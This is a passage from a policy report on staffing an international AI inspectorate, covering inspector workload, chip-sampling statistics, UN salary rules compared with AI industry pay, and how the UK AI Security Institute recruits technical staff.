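The assumption of 100 field days is nearly twice the IAEA's 2023 average. The agency recorded 14,302 days that year, or 52 for each of 275 inspectors. The assumption does match UNTalent's *Nuclear Safeguards Inspector (P3)*, a copy of an IAEA vacancy notice, which tells applicants to expect around 100 days of duty travel a year.

Both numbers could be correct. Duty travel probably includes journeys, meetings and courses that the IAEA does not count as days in the field, and some of the 275 will have been in training or in managerial posts. The lower number is safer for the formula because the person-days in the illustration are all days at a site. With 52 field days, the same visits need 177 inspectors instead of 92, and the total rises from 188 to 273.

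Inspectors spend the rest of the year on office work. Another vacancy notice, the IAEA's *Nuclear Safeguards Inspector (P3)* (2025), lists preparing for inspections, evaluating the results, reviewing camera footage and other remote data, keeping the technical file on a facility, and serving on the groups that assess each state's declarations. AI inspectors would have at least as much to do between visits. After a week at a data center, the team would have to compare job records with power readings and repeat parts of a declared training run. Moving that work to full-time analysts would free inspectors to travel, but it would add posts, and the analysts would be judging records from sites they had never seen.

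Basing inspectors closer to the sites they visit helps more. The IAEA posts some inspectors to regional offices in Toronto and Tokyo, which presumably shortens their journeys. Frontier AI companies are concentrated in the United States and China, so an AI inspectorate with an office in each country could spend much less time travelling. If that raised the average from 52 field days per inspector to 75, the inspectorate would need 123 visiting inspectors instead of 177.

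Staffing would be tightest in the first year. New IAEA inspectors train for six months before they start work. If an AI inspectorate did the same, each recruit could do at most half a year's inspections in that first year, so it would have to hire twice as many people or carry out half as many inspections.

### How long it takes to check chips

A data center may contain 100,000 chips, so inspectors would check a random sample. Suppose the operator has altered 1% of the chips, for example so that they sign false records of their work. By the formula used for the network tap, inspectors who check 299 chips have a 95% chance of catching at least one altered chip.

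The number of chips inspectors must check grows much more slowly than the size of the site. A data center with 10,000 chips requires 294 checks and one with 1,000 requires 258. In a cluster of 100 chips, 1% is a single chip, and inspectors have to check 95 to be 95% sure of finding it. The inspectorate's workload therefore depends much more on the number of sites than on the number of chips, and small sites take by far the most work per chip.

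If two inspectors work together, one handling the server while the other records the result, and each chip takes them 15 minutes, then 299 chips take the pair 75 hours, or about 19 person-days. The illustration allows 20 person-days for a visit, so a full sample would leave almost no time to look for hidden cables, read the power meters or question the staff. The inspectorate might sensibly take the full sample once a year at each site and use the other three visits for everything else. If it instead added the sample to the four existing visits, the 100 data centers would need another 1,900 person-days a year, or 19 more inspectors at 100 field days each.

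Inspectors probably can't open fewer servers by checking every chip in each one, because an operator would probably alter whole servers instead of scattering altered chips around the building. AI servers commonly hold eight chips, so inspectors could check 299 chips by opening 38 servers. But if whole servers were altered, this would amount to only 38 independent checks, with about a 32% chance of finding an altered server.

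Laboratory tests take much longer than on-site checks. Suppose a technician needs one day to take a chip apart and examine it. Sampling 299 chips a year from each of 100 data centers would take 29,900 days of laboratory work, enough for about 136 technicians, and would destroy almost 30,000 expensive chips. The inspectorate could instead draw 299 chips from the whole declared stock, about three per site, which a couple of technicians could handle. If all of them passed, the parties would be 95% sure that less than 1% of all declared chips had been altered, but they would know little about any one data center. If a single site had altered a tenth of its chips, a sample of three would include an altered chip only 27% of the time. Governments would have to decide whether they want assurance about each site or only about the whole stock before anyone could estimate the size of the laboratory.

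### How the threshold sets the size of the staff

The number of data centers affects the estimate most, and it depends on the smallest site the treaty covers. With 1,000 data centers in the illustration instead of 100, visits would take 80,000 person-days and require 812 visiting inspectors. The total would be 908 people, more than three times the IAEA's core group.

A limit on the size of training runs gives a rough idea of which sites would need inspection. An Nvidia H100 chip running at half its rated speed performs about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. A run of 10²⁶ operations, where Belfield's rules would begin, would occupy about 26,000 chips for 90 days. A run at the 10²⁴ limit that Scher and colleagues propose would need about 260 chips for the same period.

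Scher and colleagues set an even lower threshold for monitoring, at 16 chips. By the same arithmetic, 16 chips would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so the threshold leaves a wide margin against the banned runs. They would need only about two weeks to reach 10²², above which a run requires approval, and that is a reason not to raise the threshold much. But a threshold this low puts a huge number of places within the inspectorate's remit.

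Nobody seems to have a reliable count of clusters that small. Under Scher and colleagues' plan, intelligence and law-enforcement agencies would have to find them. The inspectorate would therefore learn how many sites it had to cover only after the agreement had started, when it should already have hired most of its staff.

Rough estimates range from about a dozen inspectors to several thousand, depending on the rules. Under rules like Belfield's, if five companies each carry out two very large runs a year and six inspectors spend ten days on each run, the work takes 600 person-days, or 12 inspectors at 52 field days each. If the 16-chip limit brings in 5,000 clusters of about 100 chips, and each gets the 80 person-days that the illustration gives a data center, the work would take 4,000 visiting inspectors even at 100 field days each, which is an unrealistic number for half a million chips.

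The inspectorate could treat small sites more lightly. Two inspectors could check 95 chips in three days, so one such visit a year to each of the 5,000 clusters would take 30,000 person-days, or 300 inspectors. The IAEA has lighter arrangements, called small quantities protocols, for states with little or no nuclear material. In 2023, 100 of the 190 states under safeguards had one. But the original protocol proved too lenient, and the IAEA's board decided in 2005 that it was a weakness in the system. The agency no longer draws any conclusion about states that keep the old text, as 15 did in 2024. An AI treaty could reduce visits to small sites, but inspectors should keep the right to visit them.

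Consolidating the chips would further reduce the number of inspectors needed. Scher and colleagues want to move existing chips into monitored facilities. If the owners of the 5,000 clusters moved their half a million chips into 50 data centers of 10,000 chips each, the quarterly visits would take 4,000 person-days, or 40 inspectors. Owners would resist giving up the machines in their own buildings, and some would hide them. Even so, a government that wants both a strict treaty and a small inspectorate has few other options.

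Even with a high threshold, inspectors could not ignore every data center below it. Scher and Thiergart warn that several data centers with, for example, 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a large training run, and that a government trying to cheat would probably do this. Five or six sites of that size could match the 26,000 chips. Belfield's agency might therefore have to keep track of many more data centers than the few where companies train their largest models, although it could visit most of them rarely.

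The threshold also affects how thoroughly inspectors have to check each site. In a data center with 100,000 chips, 1% of them (1,000 chips) would need more than six years to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations but only 23 days for one of 10²⁴. Under the stricter agreement, inspectors would want to catch as few as 260 altered chips, which takes a sample of about 1,150 instead of 299. At 15 minutes a chip, each full sample would take 72 person-days instead of 19.

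### Adding analysts and support staff

At the IAEA's ratio of about three safeguards staff to one inspector, the illustration's 188 inspectors would need an organization of about 560 people. The IAEA spent €190 million on safeguards in 2023, including €28 million on top of its regular budget. That is about €224,000 for each member of the safeguards staff, with equipment, laboratories and travel included. At the same rate, 560 people would cost about €125 million a year. The cost would probably be higher, because an AI inspectorate would probably have to pay its engineers more than the IAEA pays its inspectors.

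| Case | Resident inspectors | Visiting inspectors | All inspectors | With support, at the IAEA's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sites need only the IAEA's average effort | 96 | 15 | 111 | about 330 |
| The illustration | 96 | 92 | 188 | about 560 |
| 52 field days instead of 100 | 96 | 177 | 273 | about 820 |
| Two residents at each data center instead of visits | 336 | 12 | 348 | about 1,040 |
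| 30 resident posts at each company | 360 | 92 | 452 | about 1,360 |
| 1,000 data centers | 96 | 812 | 908 | about 2,700 |
| 1,000 data centers and 52 field days | 96 | 1,562 | 1,658 | about 5,000 |

The last column is the least certain. The largest totals are probably too high, because support does not grow in proportion to inspectors. An organization with 900 inspectors does not need five times as many lawyers or as much software as one with 188. Residents who spend their days inside a company also do much of their own analysis, so they should need fewer colleagues at headquarters.

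An AI inspectorate could not copy the IAEA's division of labor exactly, however. The IAEA buys or adapts instruments it has refined over decades, while an AI inspectorate would still be developing most of its tools and would need engineers for that from the start. It would also need people to run the secure computers on which it repeats a company's calculations. The few existing national AI institutes could do some of the model testing, much as outside laboratories analyze samples for the IAEA.

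For a treaty covering about ten companies and a hundred data centers, a reasonable planning range is 200 to 350 inspectors, with 600 to 1,000 staff in all. The lower end assumes close to 100 field days per inspector. The upper end assumes about half as many field days and allows for some night shifts and proper chip sampling. According to an older IAEA account, the agency recruited only 15 to 25 inspectors a year from around 250 applications. At that rate, an AI inspectorate would need 8 to 13 years to reach 200 inspectors, even if nobody left.

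## Setting pay against what AI companies offer

To hire faster than the IAEA, an AI inspectorate has to make offers that good engineers will accept, but an international body has much less freedom over pay than a company. Twenty-nine organizations, including the IAEA and the CTBTO, apply the UN common system, a shared set of grades, salaries and allowances. The International Civil Service Commission (ICSC), a panel of 15 members from 15 countries, recommends the salaries, and the UN General Assembly approves them. The OPCW is not on the commission's list of participating organizations, so a treaty could also leave an AI inspectorate outside the system.

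### How the UN sets salaries

Under the Noblemaire principle, the UN ties its pay to that of the best-paid national civil service, currently the American one, so that it can attract staff from every member state. ICSC's *Report of the International Civil Service Commission for 2025* (2025) finds that, after adjusting for exchange rates and the cost of living, cash pay in the national civil service was lower than in the United States by 25.6% in Austria, 28.0% in France, 30.0% in Germany and 36.4% in the Netherlands.

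UN staff in New York earn 17% more than comparable US officials in Washington, within a permitted range of 10 to 20% (ICSC, 2026). If rising prices in New York would push the margin above 17%, the commission holds back pay there and, as a result, in other cities.

The procedure takes no account of what companies or better-paid international organizations pay. The commission found that net pay was 26.0% higher at the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, and 30.2% higher at the World Bank, but it made no changes in response. Some members doubted that the comparison was worth making, since the World Bank earns its own income and can afford more. The commission's secretariat answered that all these organizations recruit in the same labor market. The commission also noted that UN organizations have difficulty recruiting technical staff.

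A general pay rise is unlikely. In July 2026, the commission proposed holding net pay in New York at its current level until the end of 2028 while it studies whether the margin should be smaller. If the General Assembly agrees and prices rise by 3% a year, New York salaries will lose about 7% of their purchasing power by then, and salaries in other cities will eventually lose some too. The staff federation FICSA objects in *ICSC agrees on the changes it will recommend to the General Assembly* (2026) that a freeze would damage morale and weaken the organizations. If an AI inspectorate joined the common system in 2027 or 2028, its pay gap with industry would probably widen while it was trying to hire its first staff.

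### What an inspector would earn in Vienna or The Hague

A UN employee's grade, and step within that grade, determine their gross salary. The UN deducts an internal tax called the staff assessment from this salary, at rates that rise from 17% to 34%. According to ICSC's *Salary scale for the Professional and higher categories*, a P-4 employee at step VI, in the middle of the grade, has a gross salary of $122,691 and a net base salary of $95,384. Governments generally do not tax this salary again. The United States does tax its own citizens' UN salaries, and the UN refunds them the tax, so the treaty would need a similar arrangement for American inspectors.

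The organization then adds a post adjustment, a percentage that reflects the cost of living in each city. *Post adjustment classification memo for April 2026* (Balde, 2026) gives 54.2% for Austria and 48.7% for the Netherlands. *Post adjustment classification memo for May 2026* (Pagan, 2026) lists no change for either country, so the same rates applied in May. The figures below are net base salary plus post adjustment, from the lowest to the highest step of each grade, before pension contributions and family allowances.

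| Grade | Vienna | The Hague |
|---|---|---|
| P-3 | $110,000–142,100 | $106,100–137,000 |
| P-4 | $132,700–167,300 | $127,900–161,300 |
| P-5 | $159,100–195,000 | $153,400–188,000 |

The IAEA advertises inspector posts at P-3, though a specialist with ten years' experience would more plausibly enter at P-4. That grade has 13 steps, with at least a year between steps, so moving from the first to the last takes at least twelve years.

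An increase in the published scale does not necessarily raise pay. The base scale rose by 1.6% in January 2026, but the commission cut the post adjustment to match, leaving total pay unchanged (Pagan, 2026, *Impact on the post adjustment classification of duty stations*). The UN also adjusts pay for exchange rates so that it stays steady in local currency. That same month, a P-4's monthly pay in Paris fell by $75 in dollars but rose by €7 in euros. An American comparing offers in dollars would therefore see the Vienna salary change even when it was steady in euros.

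Employees with a dependent spouse, and single parents, get a further 6%. The UN also pays allowances for children, rent and education, and it covers moving costs, which averaged $19,138 for a full removal between 2021 and 2023. The package suits people who move abroad with school-age children, but many AI engineers are younger than most such parents. One change proposed for July 2027 might help, because it would let parents use part of the education grant for early childhood instead of university.

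### What AI companies offer

An AI company usually pays its engineers a cash salary plus shares that they receive in stages (vesting), and may add a bonus for staying. Andersson Sundén and colleagues, at Uppsala University, put total pay for senior machine-learning engineers working on frontier AI at $500,000 to $3 million a year, against $80,000 to $130,000 for inspectors at the IAEA and OPCW. They give no source for either range.

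Some offers have been far larger. In the summer of 2025, Meta tried to lure researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, in some cases with packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, according to a March 2026 Wall Street Journal report republished by Mint. A single $200 million offer would exceed the yearly cost of the 560-person organization in the illustration above. Only researchers whom several companies wanted at once could command such sums. An inspectorate should not try to match these offers, and it could check training logs without hiring the researchers Meta pursued.

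These offers do affect ordinary engineers, because their employers respond. OpenAI countered with retention bonuses, which make leaving more expensive. But in December 2025 it also dropped its vesting cliff, the period that new employees had to wait before they received any shares. Somebody who leaves after a few months now keeps some shares, so the inspectorate may find it slightly easier to hire recent recruits who regret joining.

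A stock-market listing would make an AI company's new offers harder for the inspectorate to compete with. Employees of a private company can usually sell shares only when the company arranges a sale. After a listing, and usually a waiting period of some months, they can sell on any trading day, which makes the shares nearly as good as cash. But employees who joined years earlier may suddenly have enough money that salary hardly matters to them. The inspectorate should plan to recruit them in the year after a big listing, although their remaining shares would be a conflict of interest.

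### One engineer's take-home pay

The Uppsala comparison makes the gap look larger than it is. Its range for inspectors is close to UN base pay alone, which runs from $71,335 at the bottom of P-3 to $126,441 at the top of P-5. With post adjustment, the lowest P-3 salary in Vienna is $110,000 instead of $80,000. The comparison also appears to use pre-tax pay for engineers, while inspectors' pay is largely free of national income tax.

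An engineer with ten years' experience and a spouse who does not work would have a monthly base salary of $7,949 at P-4, step VI, in Vienna. Post adjustment adds $4,308 and the spouse allowance $735, and the pension contribution takes off $1,414. That leaves $11,578 a month, or about $138,900 a year. In The Hague, annual pay would be about $133,400.

The alternative is a job in California. The tax rates below are rough allowances for income tax and payroll deductions on a one-earner couple.

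| Yearly package before tax | Assumed deductions | Take-home pay | Compared with the P-4 in Vienna |
|---|---|---|---|
| $190,000 | 27% | $138,700 | the same |
| $500,000 | 35% | $325,000 | 2.3 times |
| $1 million | 42% | $580,000 | 4.2 times |
| $3 million | 50% | $1.5 million | 10.8 times |

At the lower end of the Uppsala range, the company therefore pays 2.3 times as much, compared with 3.8 times in the raw figures. The true gap is probably a little smaller, because the engineer would normally save for retirement out of the $325,000, while the inspector's pension contribution has already been deducted. An engineer who earns $190,000 in California would be no worse off financially after moving, and many competent engineers outside the frontier companies surely earn less than that.

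The value of the company's offer is also much less certain. Suppose half of the $500,000 is shares. If the shares lose half their value, the package is worth $375,000 before tax and the inspector's salary looks respectable. If they triple, it is worth $1 million. People who work at frontier AI companies tend to believe in AI, so they will probably value the package closer to the second figure, and a recruiter is unlikely to persuade them by arguing about expected value.

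### How the gap differs by specialism

Machine-learning engineers who have trained very large models are the hardest to afford, and the table above applies mainly to them. The inspectorate also needs people to run tests, write software and work out how busy a chip should be. Engineers at universities, banks and ordinary software companies can do much of this, often for less than $190,000. Putting one former frontier engineer on each team and hiring the rest elsewhere would cost much less than filling every post from the frontier companies. The inspectorate might also recruit more in countries where AI companies pay less, although people with frontier experience are concentrated in a few cities.

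**Chip designers** have also gained from the AI boom, because chip companies compete for them and pay partly in shares. For most of them, a P-4 salary would not be a raise. But the inspectorate does not need many chip designers. Their work would be to examine samples of chips for tampering and review the designs of new security functions. This work comes in batches, so it would suit a contract with a laboratory better than a career post in Vienna.

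Data-center engineers can work for cloud companies, construction firms, utilities and many other employers, and the construction boom has pushed up demand for them. But their knowledge of cooling, power and networks is not limited to three or four frontier companies. UN pay is probably competitive for many of them in Europe and for fewer in the United States. A compute cap would be much cheaper to staff than a halt to automated AI research, because the cap relies mainly on data-center engineers, while the halt relies mainly on research engineers, for whom the gap between UN and AI company pay is widest.

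**Cryptographers** work in companies, governments and universities. The salary may deter academic cryptographers less than having to leave research would, so a part-time post could attract them more than a higher pay grade.

**Arms-control analysts** mostly work for governments, international organizations and research institutes, and the UN often pays better than their other employers. In the commission's comparisons, UN pay is about 17% above US federal pay, and German federal pay is 30% below US federal pay. These figures suggest that a German official could earn roughly two-thirds more at the UN (117/70), though this is only an indication because the two comparisons use different methods. The official would also give up a secure job for one without guaranteed promotion. Even so, the inspectorate should not need a special salary to attract analysts.

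Recent cuts have probably made experienced analysts easier to find for now. FICSA puts the saving from reducing the UN workforce in 2025 at more than $1 billion, and organizations have abolished posts, moved staff and offered early retirement. That figure covers every kind of job, and most of the people leaving will know nothing about verification, but some will, and they already know how an international secretariat works. Governments that cut their own arms-control offices also make more analysts available. But a ministry that closes an office stops training junior analysts, so after a few years there will be fewer people with ten years' experience. An inspectorate founded in 2028 might have many senior analysts to choose from at first but very few by the mid-2030s, unless it trains its own.

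### Paying scarce specialists more

A treaty could give the inspectorate a separate pay scale for technical staff. Suppose a third of the 188 inspectors in the illustration, about 60 people, are engineers who would not join on the UN pay scale. Raising each from $138,900 to $325,000 would cost about $11 million a year, or roughly 8% of the illustration's budget. Matching a $1 million package would cost about $26 million. Closing half the gap to the $500,000 package would cost less than $6 million and might be enough, since a recruit who cares about the work does not need a full match.

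The objections are mostly political. Governments would pay some inspectors much more than their own ministers earn, at a time when the General Assembly wants to contain the cost of UN staff. An arms-control analyst, whose judgment may decide whether a finding holds up, would work next to an engineer earning twice as much. Other international organizations would also complain. One member of the commission recalled that a major purpose of post adjustment is to stop organizations from outbidding each other, and a high-paying AI inspectorate would probably hire the IAEA's best data analysts before it hired anyone from OpenAI.

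Singapore ties civil service salaries to the market but limits them, aiming to keep pace with the market without leading it. *Eligible civil servants to receive salary adjustments of 2% to 9%*, from its Public Service Division, describes larger increases for the grades furthest behind. However, these are small adjustments for general administrative jobs. Raising a P-4 salary in Vienna by 9% would add about $13,000, which would not persuade many engineers to take the job. Nor would adopting the World Bank's pay level, which would add about $44,000.

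**A scarcity allowance** keeps all staff on the same pay scale and adds a supplement for listed occupations. The list can change with the market. An allowance is easier to defend than a separate scale because the inspectorate can publish evidence of the shortage that justifies each supplement. But it is hard to end, because recruits who have taken out mortgages on the strength of it will lobby hard to keep it. Other groups will also argue that their skills are scarce.

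The inspectorate could copy the common system's method for reducing pay gradually. When a survey shows that a city has become cheaper, newcomers get less, and existing staff receive a transitional allowance. Under the rules in force since November 2025, pay for existing staff stays level for three months and then falls by 4% every three months, until it reaches the newcomers' level or 24 months have passed. If contracts included a similar rule for a scarcity allowance, staff would at least know what to expect.

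The inspectorate could also hire engineers at a higher grade than their duties warrant. This would not require amending a treaty, and at step VI in Vienna, P-5 pays about $27,000 a year more than P-4. But P-5 employees normally manage people, and UN organizations are trying to reduce the number of senior posts. Hiring every engineer at P-5 would also leave no promotions to offer them, in a system that already has few.

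On balance, a scarcity allowance for perhaps 60 posts looks like the best starting point. It would cost several million dollars a year, and member states could review it after three or four years without reopening the whole salary scale. If it failed to attract engineers, the inspectorate would have figures to strengthen its case for a separate scale.

### Making lower pay easier to accept

Short tours limit how much pay an engineer gives up. An engineer who leaves a $500,000 package for Vienna gives up about $372,000 in take-home pay over two years and about $930,000 over five. Someone with savings might accept the smaller loss but not the larger one. But if training takes six months, as it does at the IAEA, a two-year tour leaves only 18 months of work. Keeping 60 engineers on two-year tours would take 30 recruits a year, more than the 15 to 25 inspectors the IAEA has recruited for its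 whole inspectorate. Five-year tours would take 12. Short tours also send more people back to the companies they have just inspected.

**Joint posts with universities** would let a cryptographer or machine-learning researcher keep a laboratory and students. Their knowledge would also stay more current than a full-time inspector's. But if a full-time inspector manages 52 days in the field, a half-time one might manage 26, so the inspectorate would have to recruit and train two people to fill each full-time post. Joint appointees could not do resident inspections during term. Universities also take money from AI companies, which could create conflicts of interest. Academics who cannot publish what they have seen may find that the job does less for their careers than they expected. Joint posts would work best for people who design and attack the inspectorate's tools, because they can publish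 much of that work.

**Access to models** is one of the few attractions that money cannot easily buy. Inspectors might see unreleased models from several competing companies, not just one employer's, and learn how each company trains and tests them. Many researchers would enjoy that, but security rules would make it less appealing because inspectors could not take data out, discuss what they saw or use it in their next job. Engineers who like building models may also tire quickly of checking whether others have described theirs correctly.

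Flexible working is cheaper to offer, but the common system restricts it. In 2025, the commission decided that staff who choose to telework from outside their duty station for more than 60 working days a year should receive the lower of the two cities' post adjustments and lose their rent subsidy. An engineer who spent half the year working from Lisbon would therefore take a pay cut. The rule is reasonable for a system that pays people to live in an expensive city, but an inspectorate outside the common system could allow more remote work for staff who analyze records and do not handle secrets.

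The commission's members also noted that staff in a recent survey gave non-financial reasons for joining. But everyone surveyed had accepted UN pay, so the survey cannot show how many engineers turned it down.

### How far values outweigh money

Events in 2025 and 2026 suggest that some AI researchers put principle above pay. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused to change employees' pay in response to Meta's offers and told them they were there for the mission. By his account, Anthropic lost two people to Meta and OpenAI lost "several dozen". In early 2026, after OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its models in classified settings, at least two senior employees resigned, citing values and principles. One of them, Caitlin Kalinowski, had overseen robotics hardware and objected to surveillance without judicial oversight and to autonomous weapons that can kill without human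 authorization.

This is less encouraging for a recruiter than it looks, because Amodei was speaking at a conference for investors and had an interest in presenting his staff as loyal. His employees also kept their salaries and shares at a successful company, and preferring a few million dollars to a hundred million is a different decision from accepting $138,900. Max Schwarzer, the other senior employee who resigned from OpenAI, went to Anthropic, so he stayed in the industry.

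People who left the industry altogether are more relevant. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, quit Anthropic in February 2026, partly over a change in the company's safety policy. He warned colleagues that the world was in peril and said he would explore a poetry degree. Such cases are too few to estimate how many engineers would join an inspectorate, but they show that some people give up industry pay without receiving anything comparable. The UK and US institutes are a better test because they have hired AI researchers on government pay.

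Values can also keep people away. An engineer who leaves a company because it works with the military may not want to report to a body in which military powers have seats, and another who thinks AI will cure diseases may see inspection as obstruction. The inspectorate's mission will appeal most to people who already worry about AI. If it hires only them, the companies will say the inspectors are biased. It therefore needs to pay enough to attract some engineers with other motives, such as curiosity or a wish to live in Vienna.

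Speed might matter almost as much as salary. Schwarzer announced his resignation and his new employer in the same post, so anyone else who wanted to hire him would have had to speak to him before he left. Disputes like the one over the Pentagon contract come without warning, and people who resign in protest will often find another job within weeks. An inspectorate could keep a list of specialists whose skills and backgrounds it has already checked, and have the authority to make them an offer within a few days.

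## What the UK and US institutes learned by hiring AI researchers into government

The UK AI Security Institute has already had to hire AI specialists at roughly the speed an inspectorate would need. In 2024, it took this problem to the Civil Service Commission, the regulator that keeps British government hiring fair and open. The institute wanted some of the most heavily recruited people in their fields, who were used to starting a job about a week after applying, according to the commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The institute has since built up a technical staff of about 100 on government pay. Its American counterpart also has some very good researchers but much less money, and it lost two directors between April and July 2026.

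### Hiring without open competition

British civil servants normally get their jobs through open competition. Section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 lets the Civil Service Commission exempt an appointment when the civil service's needs justify it, or when the appointment is part of a government employment scheme. Departments can use exemptions to bring in rare skills for a fixed period. The institute's parent department argued that it had to build the team fast and could not find the skills elsewhere in government.

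The commission responded by trying out "class approvals", in which it agrees in advance on a type of role and a hiring process that includes technical and behavioral interviews. The institute can then appoint a small number of people on those terms. It reports regularly to the commission, which checks that it is meeting the conditions. As the reporting improved, the commission allowed the institute more exemptions, and it has since offered the same arrangement to other organizations.

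Outsiders can check only part of this. The commission publishes the exemptions it approves at Pay Band 2 and above, which are senior civil service grades, so the appointments of ordinary engineers presumably stay unpublished. Most of the praise for the pilot comes from people who designed it. Peter Wallich, a former adviser at the institute who now works for a nonprofit, is a slightly more independent source. In GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, he argues that well-meant practices such as name-blind recruitment and standardized panels can make it harder to identify niche talent. Under name-blind recruitment, for example, a panel cannot look up a candidate's papers.

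The exemption did not make selection less demanding. According to the AI Security Institute's *Careers*, applicants for technical posts send a CV and a short statement, take one or two skills tests, such as a technical interview or a take-home coding task, and then have two to four interviews, one of them with the institute's leaders. These steps are very unlikely to fit within a week. The commission does not report how long hiring now takes, so outsiders cannot tell how close the institute has come to the speed its candidates expect.

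### Pay in two parts

A technical recruit gets a civil service base salary and a "technical talent allowance" in the same paycheck. The rates below come from *Misuse Red Team*, the AI Security Institute's advertisement for researchers who attack the safeguards of AI models. Applications closed on 30 September 2026.

| Level | Total salary | Base salary | Technical allowance | Allowance as share of total |
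|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–75,000 | £39,850 | £25,150–35,150 | 39–47% |
| 4 | £85,000–95,000 | £47,355 | £37,645–47,645 | 44–50% |
| 5 | £105,000–115,000 | £61,620 | £43,380–53,380 | 41–46% |
| 6 | £125,000–135,000 | £74,605 | £50,395–60,395 | 40–45% |
| 7 | £145,000 | £74,605 | £70,395 | 49% |

In practice, this is a scarcity allowance, and it can double an engineer's base salary. Levels 6 and 7 have the same base, so the raise for reaching level 7, the top level, comes entirely from the allowance. The allowance also costs the government less than an equal raise in base salary, because the employer's pension contribution is 28.97% of base salary only. At level 7 that contribution is about £21,600, and it would be £42,000 if it were calculated on the whole salary.

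A New York Times article from May 2026, republished by The Indian Express, confirms that staff below the senior leaders can earn at most £145,000 (about $195,000). It also reports that many employees turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. At recent UK tax rates, £145,000 leaves about £88,600, or roughly $119,000, after income tax and national insurance. An unmarried engineer in the middle of the UN's P-4 grade in Vienna would take home about $130,000, even after pension contributions.

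The UN scale would therefore already match the best ordinary salary at the institute, which has still hired former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. That weakens but doesn't refute the argument that UN pay rules out good AI researchers, because the institute's recruits may have given up less than a comparison of salaries indicates. Somebody who leaves Google DeepMind for the institute can stay in London, keep publishing and return to industry with a stronger reputation. Outsiders also don't know how many people turned the institute down.

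UN experience requirements could also exclude young experts. Xander Davies, one of the two leaders of the red team, was 25 in May. UN organizations usually want about five years' experience for a P-3 post, so he would probably not have qualified for the grade at which the IAEA recruits inspectors, let alone one senior enough to lead a team.

### Foreign staff and security clearance

The UK institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts, which are the hardest to fill, and can sponsor their visas. Its other posts follow the civil service's nationality rules, which require, for instance, Commonwealth citizenship or a settled right to live in Britain.

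Security clearance is harder to open to recent arrivals. Every red team recruit must pass a criminal record check and a basic identity and background check, and the institute strongly prefers people who are eligible for a counter-terrorist check. That check and the next level of clearance usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK. The highest level usually requires ten, so a researcher who moved to London in 2024 would have to wait until about 2034. Not every job needs vetting, but Wallich says the long and restrictive process can stop experts from sharing what they know in classified meetings. A foreign engineer who finds a serious flaw in a model may be unable to attend the meeting where officials discuss what to do about it.

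### How many people the institute has, and who has left

Published figures for the AI Security Institute's size seem to conflict. In May 2026, the New York Times put the whole institute at roughly 100 employees. A month later, the institute's *About* page listed "100+ technical staff" separately from the policy, operations and strategy teams. The newspaper probably counted only the technical staff, in which case the institute is considerably larger.

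The government launched the institute in November 2023, so its technical staff grew by a little under 40 a year, after departures. An inspectorate that grew as fast would reach 200 inspectors in about five years, compared with 8 to 13 years at the IAEA's old rate of recruitment. Five years is probably optimistic, because the institute inherited some staff from an earlier government taskforce, and the inspectorate would have to train its recruits for months before they inspected anything.

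Answers to parliamentary questions don't seem to have included a turnover rate, so outsiders can judge only from visible departures, which are mostly at the top. Oliver Ilott, the founding director, moved up to a senior post in the parent department in 2025. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer of the intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced him as interim director, as Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* first reported. By September 2026, Henry de Zoete was director. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, took on a second job as the prime minister's AI adviser in 2025, and the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced her new role in September. By November, the careers page described Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, and Yarin Gal, a research director, as former staff.

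Three directors in three years is a lot, but Ilott and Leung both stayed in government, and directors' tenures don't show how long ordinary engineers stay. Some turnover is also unavoidable when a department uses exemptions to hire people for fixed periods.

Irving has publicly explained why he joined the institute and why he left. He had led research teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before starting at the institute in April 2024. In *Why I joined AISI*, he gave two main reasons. He thought that safety research was advancing too slowly compared with AI itself, and that he could achieve more at the institute than in a company's safety team because very few senior researchers did technical work close to policy. He asked many people for advice, and all but one favored the institute. He also admitted that safety work inside a company had made him uneasy, because it speeds up AI development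 as well as making it safer.

Irving announced his departure in *Reflections on AISI* (Irving, 2026). He was moving back to the San Francisco area for family reasons and would set up a nonprofit for alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend). He called the institute his favorite job so far and planned to stay on as an adviser. When he left DeepMind, he had expected to give up most technical research because he thought serious safety work needed a company's models and computers. He now calls that "a bad take". Some research is still easier inside a company, such as work that requires full access to the inner workings of the best models, but he found much more to do outside than he had assumed. He also reports that friction with the rest of government has eased in many ways because good results earned the institute more freedom.

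The essay also invites experienced researchers to apply for Irving's post, which is a reason to discount some of its praise. His reason for leaving is still informative. He left because of where his family wanted to live, and he does not mention pay in either essay. An inspectorate in Vienna could lose people for the same reason, and it would have less chance than London of recruiting them locally. Offices near the companies would save travel time and might also help the inspectorate keep some of these people.

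Recruitment seems to have paused in the autumn. On 12 October, the AI Security Institute's job board showed eight openings, at least four of which only invited "expressions of interest", including one for a research director. By 23 November, the careers page listed no technical roles, although an engineer's post in workplace technology was still open. The institute was not short of money, as the government had promised it an additional £120 million on 24 October, on top of a budget of £66 million a year, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

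The institute may not have created posts with the new money yet. The government also disbanded the institute's parent department in July and is moving its work into a new one. According to Computer Weekly, Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, told the chamber that such a reorganization takes 12 months, or three generations of frontier models. A shortage of applicants is a less likely explanation, because an employer short of applicants would normally keep advertising.

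The pause limits what the institute can do for others. Burnham made his offer to other countries a week after the careers page listed no technical vacancies, and 10 Downing Street also offered AI companies the institute's help with independent evaluations. The institute's hundred or so technical staff already test new models for the British government, and they would have to take on this extra work while drafting the promised international standards. The government also plans to spend £100 million on a national AI Biosecurity Lab, which will probably try to hire some of the same biologists.

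### The American center

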